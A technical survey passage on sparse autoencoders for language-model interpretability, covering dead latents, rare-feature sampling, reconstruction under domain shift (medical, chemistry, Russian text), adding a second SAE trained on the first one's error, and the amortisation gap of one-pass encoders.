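Tokens in real text are not independent. A latent for chess may fire 20 times in an article about a tournament and then stay silent for thousands of articles. Suppose that a latent fires in a small share of documents, $m$ times on average in each of them. It stays silent only if the sample contains none of those documents, which has a probability of about

$$e^{-pN/m}$$

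Clustering has the same effect as dividing the sample size by $m$. If $p$ is one in a million and $m$ = 20, there is a 61% probability that the latent does not fire in 10 million tokens, compared with under 0.01% without clustering. The sample would need 200 million tokens to bring the probability back under 0.01%. A working latent can therefore be classed as dead even with the usual window.

The number of separate documents matters more than the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so 10 million tokens make up about 156,000 passages, compared with about 4,900 for contexts of 2,048 tokens. The short passages are a much better sample of subjects, as long as they come from different documents.

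A benchmark is an extreme case of clustering because all its problems resemble one another. Another thousand school arithmetic problems would add many tokens but few new subjects, and a latent for chess would stay inactive however many of these problems the evaluation included.

### Dead rates and their conditions

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 34 million latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents. Fewer than 300 fired per token, so a live latent fired on average at most once in about 39,000 tokens. Many must have fired far less often than that, so the 65% counted as dead could include some that were only rare.

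Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Dead rates depend on the model that supplies the activations, as well as on dictionary size and training method. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

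| SAE | Latents | Silent for | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 10 million tokens | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 10 million tokens | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 10 million tokens | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, no countermeasures | 2 million | 10 million tokens | up to 90% |
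| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, with countermeasures | 16 million | 10 million tokens | 7% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 4,096 | 1 million tokens | 0% |
| Simon and colleagues, GPT-2 | 8,192 | 100,000 examples | near 0% |
| Simon and colleagues, AlphaFold3 | 8,192 | 100,000 examples | 72% |

In ESM3, another protein model, the rate of dead latents ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, though these models were all fairly small.

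### Two routes to death

Simon and colleagues trace most of these differences to the mean of the activation vectors. In AlphaFold3, a few entries of the vector are large on every input and hardly vary. (The massive activations that distort FVU are different, because they occur at only a few tokens.) At the start of training, the encoder's directions are random and its offsets are zero. The input to latent $i$ then has two parts:

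$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation vector, so the first part is the same for every input and only the second depends on the content. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts from −10, and the other entries rarely lift it above zero. With a weight of +0.01, the latent starts from +10 and fires on every input.

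Latents that point away from the mean activation die because their input to the ReLU is always negative. Random directions point away from the mean as often as towards it, so up to half the dictionary can die this way.

In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also die if it is never among the $k$ largest. On every input, TopK keeps the latents that align best with the mean. In the worst case, it always keeps the same $k$ latents, which leaves 99.2% of a dictionary of 8,192 latents dead when $k$ = 64.

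The severity depends on the length of the mean compared with the typical variation around it, $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the share of $n$ latents that are dead at the start, judged on $N$ examples, is

$$P(\text{dead at the ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

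where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. For 100,000 examples, $C$ is about 4.26. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, which gives 39% dead at the ReLU and 98% never in the top 64. The second figure matches the 98% that Simon and colleagues found before training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial dead rate was 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

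Rarity alone does not explain why these latents are dead. With 10 million examples instead of 100,000, $C$ rises to 5.2 and the share dead at the ReLU falls only from 39% to 36%. Simon and colleagues report that measured dead rates level off by about 100,000 examples. But their SAEs are small, and an average latent fires once in 128 tokens. In a dictionary with millions of latents, the rate would probably need far more examples to level off.

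### How dead latents revive

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so training can't repair it directly. One remedy is resampling, which periodically restarts dead latents using examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues introduced another, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It takes the error that the live latents leave, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and has the 512 dead latents with the largest inputs produce a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of it:

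$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

This adds about 10% to the compute used in training. They also initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to the two measures together.

Both remedies use reconstruction errors on the training text. If that text is web pages without code, a revived latent learns something the dictionary still reconstructs poorly in web pages. A low dead rate on web text is therefore no evidence that the dictionary covers code.

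Simon and colleagues studied revival on synthetic data. Latents that were dead because their activations fell outside the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 training steps, because the active latents' activations gradually shrank and others moved into the top $k$. Latents that were dead because the ReLU set their activations to zero could revive only once the SAE's constant vector $\mathbf{b}$, which these SAEs also subtract from the input, had learned the mean. When the researchers froze $\mathbf{b}$, these latents stayed dead.

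Learning the mean is slow when the mean is large. With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, $\mathbf{b}$ covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ around 20, it covered about 90% in 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it covered only 50–70% in that time, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

AuxK doesn't speed this up. As the winners reduce their activations, some latents drop below zero and die at the ReLU, and AuxK helps by preventing many of these new deaths. That would explain why it helps most at moderate values of $\gamma$.

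The more direct remedy is to set $\mathbf{b}$ to the mean before training starts. On one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with AuxK, and almost none with this change. An SAE with 2,048 latents trained this way also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an ordinary SAE four times as large.

The remedy failed on the genomic model Evo1, where 58% of latents remained dead after training. Four directions hold 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, so TopK doesn't select latents that don't align with them. Rescaling the directions to equal variance removed the problem.

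By the same algebra, a change of text may stop a latent from firing. An SAE trained on web pages has learned the web mean. If code has a different mean, each latent's input shifts by a constant, and some latents could stop firing on code regardless of what the code contains. For randomly directed latents, the effect should be small unless the means are far apart. In the earlier invented example, the squared distance between the two means was 15 and the variance on code was 60, so the ratio corresponding to $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{15/60}$ = 0.5. Simon and colleagues saw few latents die at such low values. But a trained latent for a rare feature usually has a negative offset that keeps it from firing most of the time, so a modest shift might be enough to stop it from firing at all.

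### Synthetic data with known features

Latents can die even when the training data contains many examples of every feature. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, built activation vectors from 1,024 known directions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions were unrelated, TopK SAEs had few dead latents. When all the directions shared a large common component, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. About 41% died in an SAE with a different penalty, which the researchers designed for this problem. The researchers used neither resampling nor an auxiliary loss.

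Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that monotonous data doesn't fully explain dead latents. They argue that similar directions make the ideal sparse code change abruptly when the input changes slightly, and that a one-layer encoder can't reproduce these abrupt changes. The mechanism Simon and colleagues describe may also contribute. If the active directions all have positive strengths, their common component also gives the data a large mean.

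*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger set of 16,384 known features, some correlated or nested inside others. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples and used 1 million samples to count dead latents. BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents when only 15 latents were active per sample. The increase was larger for Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input on its own. Standard L1 SAEs did not have this problem if the researchers increased the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training.

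The "dead" latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window. In real text, such a latent might represent a rare feature. Here that is practically impossible, because the rarest feature occurs in about one sample in 2,000. A latent that tracked it would fire about 500 times in a million samples, and the probability that it never fired would be $e^{-500}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training has settled into a poor local solution. For a language model, nobody knows the true frequencies, so a latent that almost never fires could represent a rare feature or result from a training failure.

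### Counting unused latents after a change of text

No published study seems to have measured what share of a single SAE's latents goes unused on web text, code and reasoning traces at equal token counts. The rates in the table above can't replace that measurement, because none of them compares the same SAE on two kinds of text.

To measure the unused share, researchers would first run the SAE on a large held-out sample of its training text, perhaps 100 million tokens, and keep the set $A$ of latents that fire. They would then draw samples of web text, code and reasoning traces with the same number of tokens $N$, the same context length and a similar number of documents. For each sample, the unused share is

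$$U_{\text{text}}(N) = \frac{\#\{i \in A : \text{latent } i \text{ is silent in } N \text{ tokens}\}}{\#A}$$

The effect of switching to code is $U_{\text{code}}(N) - U_{\text{web}}(N)$. Without the web sample, the share would include every latent that does not activate only because the sample is short. Several web samples would show how much the share varies by chance.

Measuring the unused share of latents at a single sample size isn't enough. The table shows this share for the imaginary dictionary from before, on web text and on two invented kinds of code. The dictionary's firing rates on web text range from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and the calculation treats tokens as independent. In one kind of code, half the latents at each rate fire a tenth as often as on web text. In the other, a tenth of the latents at each rate never fire, and the rest fire as often as on web text.

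| Tokens | Web text | Code, half the latents rarer | Code, a tenth never fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 32% | 44% | 39% |
| 1 million | 9% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 million | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At 1 million tokens, code that activates some latents less often looks almost the same as code that never activates them. With more tokens, the excess of inactive latents disappears in the first case but remains in the second.

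The number of latents active per token also affects how many go unused. If an SAE fires more latents on unfamiliar text, as the FineWeb-Edu SAEs did on scrambled paragraphs, fewer will go unused, even if many of the extra ones fire in error. In a TopK SAE, when some latents stop firing, others have to fire more often. Researchers should therefore report L0 alongside the unused share. They should also report what share of all firings on web text came from the latents that stopped firing, because losing 30% of the latents matters little if they accounted for 0.1% of the firings.

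The share of unused latents is easiest to interpret together with FVU. If 40% of 24,576 live latents go unused on code, about 14,700 remain. A low FVU would mean that these are enough to reconstruct code, and that code covers fewer subjects than the web. A high FVU would mean that the SAE reconstructs code badly while much of its dictionary is unused, as one would expect if it had learned those latents to represent other subjects in its training text.

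## Medical text and the gain from training on the target domain

An SAE trained on web pages can leave much of its dictionary unused on text about a single subject and still lack latents for that subject's details. One remedy is to train an SAE on that subject alone. O'Neill and colleagues did this for medicine and argue that researchers should build such specialised SAEs instead of ever larger general ones.

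### SAEs for medical exam questions

The JumpReLU SAEs were trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They had 16,384 or 65,536 latents for the 2B model, and between 16,384 and about a million for the 9B model. Each SAE was trained on 49 million tokens.

About 94% of the 195,000 examples in the medical corpus come from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and most of the rest come from US licensing exams. Only 450 contain research abstracts, and none are clinical notes. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into the same layout so that the SAEs wouldn't need many latents to represent differences in formatting.

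The study doesn't specify whether the 15–20% gain in explained variance over Gemma Scope is relative or in percentage points. If a Gemma Scope SAE explained 70% of the variance, the medical SAE would explain about 80–84% with a relative gain, or 85–90% with a gain in percentage points. Loss recovered and cosine similarity were also higher for the medical SAEs. Neither set of SAEs showed much shrinkage, so shrinkage can't explain the gap.

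To score interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe each latent from passages on which it fires. A language model then had to predict from the description alone whether the latent fires on other passages. The medical SAEs achieved higher F1 scores overall. These are some of the latents the researchers list:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "get" and its variations | 0.99 |
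| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |

The latents listed for the two kinds of SAE differ in subject, but their descriptions fit equally well on average. Both full lists have an average F1 of about 0.95. A latent for mononucleosis is surely more useful for studying a diagnosis than one for "often", but F1 doesn't measure that.

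### Error that a linear map can predict

To find out what the medical SAEs had learned in addition, O'Neill and colleagues examined the error that each SAE leaves. They used a method that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, had developed for general text. It fits a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that predicts the error vector from the original activation as well as possible, which splits the error into two parts:

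$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

A missing latent tends to produce linear error. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a unit direction $\mathbf{v}$ that is perpendicular to all the other features. The error then contains the whole component $(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$, which is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$, so $\mathbf{B}$ can predict it exactly. If the dictionary does have a latent for $\mathbf{v}$, but it fires only when the component exceeds a threshold, the error is the full component below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear map can reproduce. In real models features overlap, so the two faults can't be separated this cleanly.

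Engels and colleagues tested Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs on about 247,000 activation vectors from the Pile. They fitted a map from the activation to the SAE's error vector on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. A simpler probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so the size of the reconstruction error can largely be predicted from the activation.

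Wider dictionaries left less linear error, as expected if they had learned some of the missing directions. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error at a given L0 hardly changed with width. If that pattern continues, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error.

The evidence that the two parts differ in kind is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and the latents from the nonlinear part scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. But the new SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, which is supposedly unlearnable. Both parts also damaged the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

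On Gemma 2 9B, the error of the medical SAEs was less linearly predictable than that of the Gemma Scope SAEs. This supports the view that they had learned medical directions that the general dictionaries lacked. Their nonlinear FVU, however, was higher. This is the nonlinear error as a share of the variance of the activations, and it is roughly

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx (1-R^2)\,\mathrm{FVU}$$

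where $R^2$ is the share of the error that the linear map predicts. In an invented example, a general SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and an $R^2$ of 0.5, which gives 0.15 of linear and 0.15 of nonlinear error. A medical SAE with an FVU of 0.20 and an $R^2$ of 0.2 has 0.04 and 0.16. The total error has fallen by a third, but the nonlinear part has grown slightly.

The SAEs trained by O'Neill and colleagues have a smaller total error, but their higher nonlinear FVU on the same text means that the nonlinear part of the error is larger. The paper describes this part as smaller. One possible cause of the increase is that the encoder activates its latents less accurately, perhaps because 49 million tokens are too few to train it well.

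### Held-out text, sparsity and format

The study does not describe a separate test set. Training and the interpretability test each used 49 million of the corpus's roughly 50 million tokens, so the scores probably come mostly from text the SAEs were trained on. Each SAE was trained for about one pass over the corpus, which limits memorisation, but the largest dictionary has one latent for every 47 training tokens and could well have stored some individual questions. Testing on held-out exam questions would show whether it did, but only tests on clinical notes or research articles would show how far the gain extends within medicine.

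Sparsity is less of a concern, because the researchers compared whole curves of explained variance against L0. For Gemma 2 9B, however, they raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as they increased the width, so the curves mix the two effects. They also don't specify whether the L0 values for Gemma Scope were measured on the medical questions or taken from the published labels. Unfamiliar text often activates more latents than the labelled number, so using the labels would make Gemma Scope look better than it is. Their formula for explained variance would do the same, because it ignores any constant offset in the error. In both cases, the medical SAEs' true advantage on this text would be larger than reported.

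The uniform layout of the training data is a more serious problem. The same arrangement of question, options and answer appears 195,000 times, so some of the medical SAEs' advantage may come from representing exam questions rather than medicine. An SAE trained on law exams in the same layout would separate these effects. An SAE trained with the same code on 49 million tokens of general text would also be a fairer baseline than Gemma Scope. The study includes neither SAE, and it doesn't test the medical SAEs on general text.

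### A FineWeb-Edu SAE on chemistry, Russian and diplomacy

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They first trained a BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents on FineWeb-Edu, using the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B after layer 24. They tested it on chemistry texts, Russian web pages and United Nations debates, and ran the same tests on a Llama Scope SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

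| Test text | FineWeb-Edu SAE, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama Scope SAE, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web text | 0.719 (50) | 0.672 (55) |
| UN debates | 0.693 (56) | 0.668 (55) |
| Chemistry | 0.571 (47) | 0.551 (52) |
| Russian web pages | 0.455 (57) | 0.657 (54) |

The FineWeb-Edu SAE's FVU rises from 0.28 on general text to 0.43 on chemistry and 0.55 on Russian, but changes little on UN debates. Of the seven foreign languages tested, Japanese had the lowest explained variance (0.348) and Dutch the highest (0.568).

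The Llama Scope SAE loses about as much on chemistry but almost nothing on Russian. The difference on Russian is probably largely because FineWeb-Edu is an English corpus, although the language models also differ. Selecting the corpus for educational value does not seem to have reduced the loss on chemistry. School-level pages may explain what a molecule is without covering the vocabulary of specialist texts.

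Massive activations don't seem to distort these scores much. If they did, explained variance would be close to the 99.96% that Delisle and Tan measured on the same Qwen model.

L0, the number of active latents, barely changes with the type of text, and on chemistry it falls. Monitoring L0 alone would not have revealed a 50% increase in unexplained variance.

### Fine-tuning on the new text

The simplest way to adapt an SAE is to continue training all its weights on the new text. Koriagin and colleagues did this with a billion tokens from each domain. On chemistry, explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.837, while L0 rose from 47 to 50. The adapted SAE reconstructs chemistry better than the original SAE reconstructs general text, so chemistry is not hard to reconstruct. Training on web pages instead of chemistry raises FVU on chemistry by 0.27.

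Tuning the SAE on chemistry makes it much worse at reconstructing general text. The fraction of variance it explains there falls from 0.719 to 0.448, even though it now activates 95 latents per token instead of 50. The loss would be larger at equal L0. As in the chat experiment, each SAE does best on the kind of text it was trained on.

The team also tried three methods that change less of the original SAE, again with a billion tokens per domain. Each cell of the next table gives explained variance on the new text, then on general text.

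| Change to the FineWeb-Edu SAE | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.571 / 0.719 | 0.455 / 0.719 | 0.693 / 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.837 / 0.448 | 0.829 / 0.517 | 0.850 / 0.515 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.725 / 0.719 | 0.774 / 0.719 |
| 1,024 new latents in the same SAE | 0.726 / 0.714 | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.774 / 0.716 |
| 1,024 latents copied from the fine-tuned SAE | 0.590 / 0.715 | 0.505 / 0.702 | 0.703 / 0.719 |

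The fine-tuning row gives a rough idea of how much the medical SAEs might lose on general text. Fine-tuning raised explained variance by 16 points on UN debates and lowered it by 20 points on general text. The 16-point gain is close to the medical gain, if that is also measured in points. An SAE trained on exam questions from the start could lose more, because it was never trained on general text.

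### A second SAE for the error

The method that Koriagin and colleagues recommend, SAE Boost, leaves the original SAE untouched and adds a small second one. The second SAE receives the same activation vector as input, but its target is the error that the first one makes on the new text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \hat{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{x})\big\|_2^2$$

The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}+\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which fire per token on the new domain. Its decoder has no constant vector, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire. It therefore adds little on general text, where L0 rises by at most one. In the blind test described in the first section, raters preferred the latents of mathematics SAEs that, like this one, were trained on another SAE's error.

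SAE Boost achieves 52% to 72% of the gain from full fine-tuning, with almost no degradation on general text. The additional active latents explain little of this gain. Judging by Delisle and Tan's measurements on Gemma Scope, five more active latents would lower FVU by perhaps 0.01, whereas the second SAE lowered it by 0.145 on chemistry.

Adding the 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and training only those works about as well. It gives slightly better results on chemistry and Russian, but it needs more active latents (71 against 62 on Russian) and does a little more damage on general text. Koriagin and colleagues think the new latents compete with the old ones. Copying back the latents that fine-tuning changed most works poorly, perhaps because those latents originally represented general features and still partly do.

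The effect on the language model is harder to judge. Adding the second SAE to the FineWeb-Edu SAE lowered cross-entropy from 4.716 to 2.060 on Russian and from 0.935 to 0.767 on chemistry. Koriagin and colleagues define the measure as a change in cross-entropy, but the value on general text is 2.385, which looks like the total cross-entropy of the model with the SAE spliced in. Without the value for the intact model, the figures don't show how much the SAEs still raise cross-entropy.

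The second SAE's new latents seem to fill gaps in the original dictionary. One fires on oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three closest original latents concern numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The new latents also scored higher for interpretability, averaging 0.75 against 0.67 for the original ones. But the team scored the new latents on chemistry text and the original ones on FineWeb-Edu, and a latent may simply be easier to describe when all the text is about one subject.

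Several of these additions can be used together. With second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates all active, explained variance fell by about 0.01 or less on each domain and stayed above 0.71 on general text. A researcher could therefore keep one general SAE with stable labels and add a small SAE for each subject.

However, the method needs a lot of text. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, presumably because their latents still fired on that text when they shouldn't have. This reduction disappeared only after about 200 million tokens. The medical corpus has 50 million, so a second SAE trained on it might well make reconstruction of general text worse, at least after a single pass.

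### Oversampling a topic

Another option is to change the mix of text before training. Anthropic did this when it added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data of its SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and obtained more specific latents. The frequency argument explains why a small addition can be enough. If a share $\alpha$ of the training tokens comes from the topic, feature $i$ occurs with frequency

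$$p_i = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{general}} + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{topic}}$$

Suppose a feature occurs at one token in a million in general text and at one in a thousand in text on the topic. With $\alpha$ = 5%, it occurs at about one token in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as in general text. Features that occur only in general text become just 5% rarer.

A small addition of text on one topic should therefore worsen reconstruction of other text only slightly. In a dictionary of fixed size, each latent gained for the topic displaces one for something else, but the displaced latents would mostly be for the rarest features, which contribute little to average reconstruction. Those features could still matter to someone who studies them. Anthropic reports no figures for the share of synthetic text, the gain in reconstruction or the loss on other text, so nobody can compare its result with the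 table above. Oversampling also means training the SAE on the new mix, which takes a lot of compute for a dictionary with 34 million latents, and labels from an earlier SAE may no longer apply.

In a related test, Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE on different mixtures of general text and UN debates for different numbers of steps. SAE Boost gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of text than any of the fine-tuned SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours SAE Boost, because it had 1,024 extra latents and the fine-tuned SAEs had none.

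### How much text, and which tokens

Specialised corpora are often small, so the amount of text needed to train an SAE matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from FineWeb and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They tested four kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

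The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The loss recovered values are for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 80 of them active. A latent is shared if it passes Paulo and Belrose's test against the 500-million SAE, which requires its encoder and decoder to match the same latent in that SAE, both with cosine similarity above 0.7. A latent has a consistent counterpart if its encoder and decoder match the same latent, regardless of cosine similarity.

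| Training activations | Loss recovered | Consistent counterpart | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 98.7% | – | – |

Reconstruction approaches its final quality long before the dictionary settles. Loss recovered makes SAEs trained on few activations look better than they are, since training on 5 million activations leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the 1.3% left after 500 million. Even so, SAEs trained on 50 million come close to the reference. The medical SAEs had about that many, so more text might not improve their reconstruction much, but a longer run could replace many of their individual latents. A dictionary trained on a narrow corpus may need less data to settle, but Ghosh and colleagues tested only web text.

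Part of the instability may come from shorter training. The researchers report that every budget had the same number of optimisation steps and that each activation was used once. But with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. The shares may also be higher than they would be for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs printed, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights.

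They also compared two ways of choosing the activations. Random sampling keeps the mix of the original text. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it favours unusual ones. At 5 million activations, farthest-point sampling recovered 95.1% of the loss, against 97.9% for random sampling. But it scored better on interpretability in 79% of comparisons across all models and budgets.

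However, these SAEs differed in sparsity. The activations chosen by farthest-point sampling were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. On ordinary text, the resulting SAE activated only 51 latents per token instead of 80, probably because its threshold was learned on the longer vectors. Fewer active latents usually mean worse reconstruction. They also seem to raise interpretability scores, since the randomly sampled SAEs with 80 active latents scored higher than those with 160 (0.815 against 0.758 at 5 million activations). The choice of activations may therefore have affected both reconstruction and interpretability mainly by changing the number of active latents.

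The same problem can arise when someone trains an SAE on a specialized domain or oversamples a topic. A threshold estimated on the selected text may let too many or too few latents fire on other text, as it did when the SAE tuned on chemistry activated 95 latents on general text. Re-estimating the threshold on the text of interest would bring L0 back to its target without retraining the dictionary.

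## New combinations of known features: whether the encoder or the dictionary fails

Unfamiliar text often combines familiar features in new ways, such as legal language inside a source file. An SAE can reconstruct the activation vector for such a combination badly because its dictionary lacks a direction that the vector contains. It then needs new latents, like those Koriagin and colleagues added for chemistry. New latents are unnecessary if the dictionary already contains the direction but the encoder fails to activate the latent for it, which can also happen with new combinations.

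### Three directions in a plane

Take three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

In the training data, feature 2 occurs with feature 1 or with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiments with a similar arrangement.

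Suppose the decoder has learned all three directions exactly and the encoder uses ReLU. Latent 1 should return the strength of feature 1 regardless of the strength of feature 2, so its encoder direction must satisfy $\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{d}_1=1$ and $\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{d}_2=0$. The only solution is $\mathbf{e}_1=(1,1/\sqrt3)$. The same reasoning gives $\mathbf{e}_3=-\mathbf{e}_1$ for latent 3. With these directions, both latents are correct on every training example.

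Now let features 1 and 3 occur together, with strengths $a$ and $c$. The encoder returns

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-c),\qquad f_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a)$$

If the strengths are equal, latents 1 and 3 are both inactive. Latent 2 is inactive too, because $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_3$ points directly away from $\mathbf{d}_2$. The reconstruction is zero even though the dictionary could represent the input perfectly, so the failure is in the encoder.

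If the decoder lacked $\mathbf{d}_3$ instead, the best reconstruction of $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_3$ that any encoder could produce would be $\tfrac12\mathbf{d}_1$, which misses three quarters of the squared length.

### One pass or a search

An SAE's encoder computes all activations in one pass, using weights it learned from the training text. Sparse coding, an older method, instead solves a separate problem for each input:

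$$\min_{f_i\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}-\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The gap between the encoder's one-pass answer and the optimal one is called the amortisation gap, because the SAE uses a single trained encoder for all these problems instead of solving each one separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

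FISTA, a common search algorithm, works as follows:

1. Set all activations to zero.
2. Compute the residual $\mathbf{r}$, the part of the input that the current activations don't reconstruct.
3. Change each activation by $\eta\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}-\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and set negative results to zero.
4. Repeat from step 2, typically 100 to 300 times. To speed this up, FISTA starts each step from a point slightly further along the direction of the last change.

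In the example with $a=c=1$, a step size of 2/3 and a negligible penalty, activations 1 and 3 both rise to 0.33 after one step, 0.56 after two and, even without the speed-up, 0.98 after ten. Latent 2 stays at zero. The search finds the new combination because it uses only the input and the dictionary, not which features occurred together in training.

Matching pursuit is a simpler search. It picks the latent that best matches the residual, subtracts its contribution and repeats. It never revises an earlier activation, so when two latents have overlapping directions, the one it picks first absorbs part of the other's contribution. Gradient pursuit, a related method, readjusts the activations of the latents already chosen at every step. Both can stop after a fixed number of latents, which makes it easy to match an SAE's L0.

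### Why one pass can't always be right

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when $N$ features share $M<N$ dimensions and at least two can be active together, a one-pass encoder cannot always recover them all, even if a search could.

The proof uses an $N\times N$ table of the inputs to each latent's ReLU when the features are presented one at a time. Each diagonal entry must equal the feature's strength. When features $i$ and $j$ occur together, their contributions add up, but latent $i$ must still return only feature $i$'s strength, so feature $j$ must contribute zero to it. Since this holds for every pair, the table is zero off the diagonal and has rank $N$. But the inputs all passed through $M$ dimensions, so the rank can be at most $M$, which is less than $N$, a contradiction.

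The three-feature example has the same problem. Latent 2 would need an encoder vector perpendicular to both $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$, but the only such vector in a plane is zero, so latent 2 is somewhat inaccurate even on the training data.

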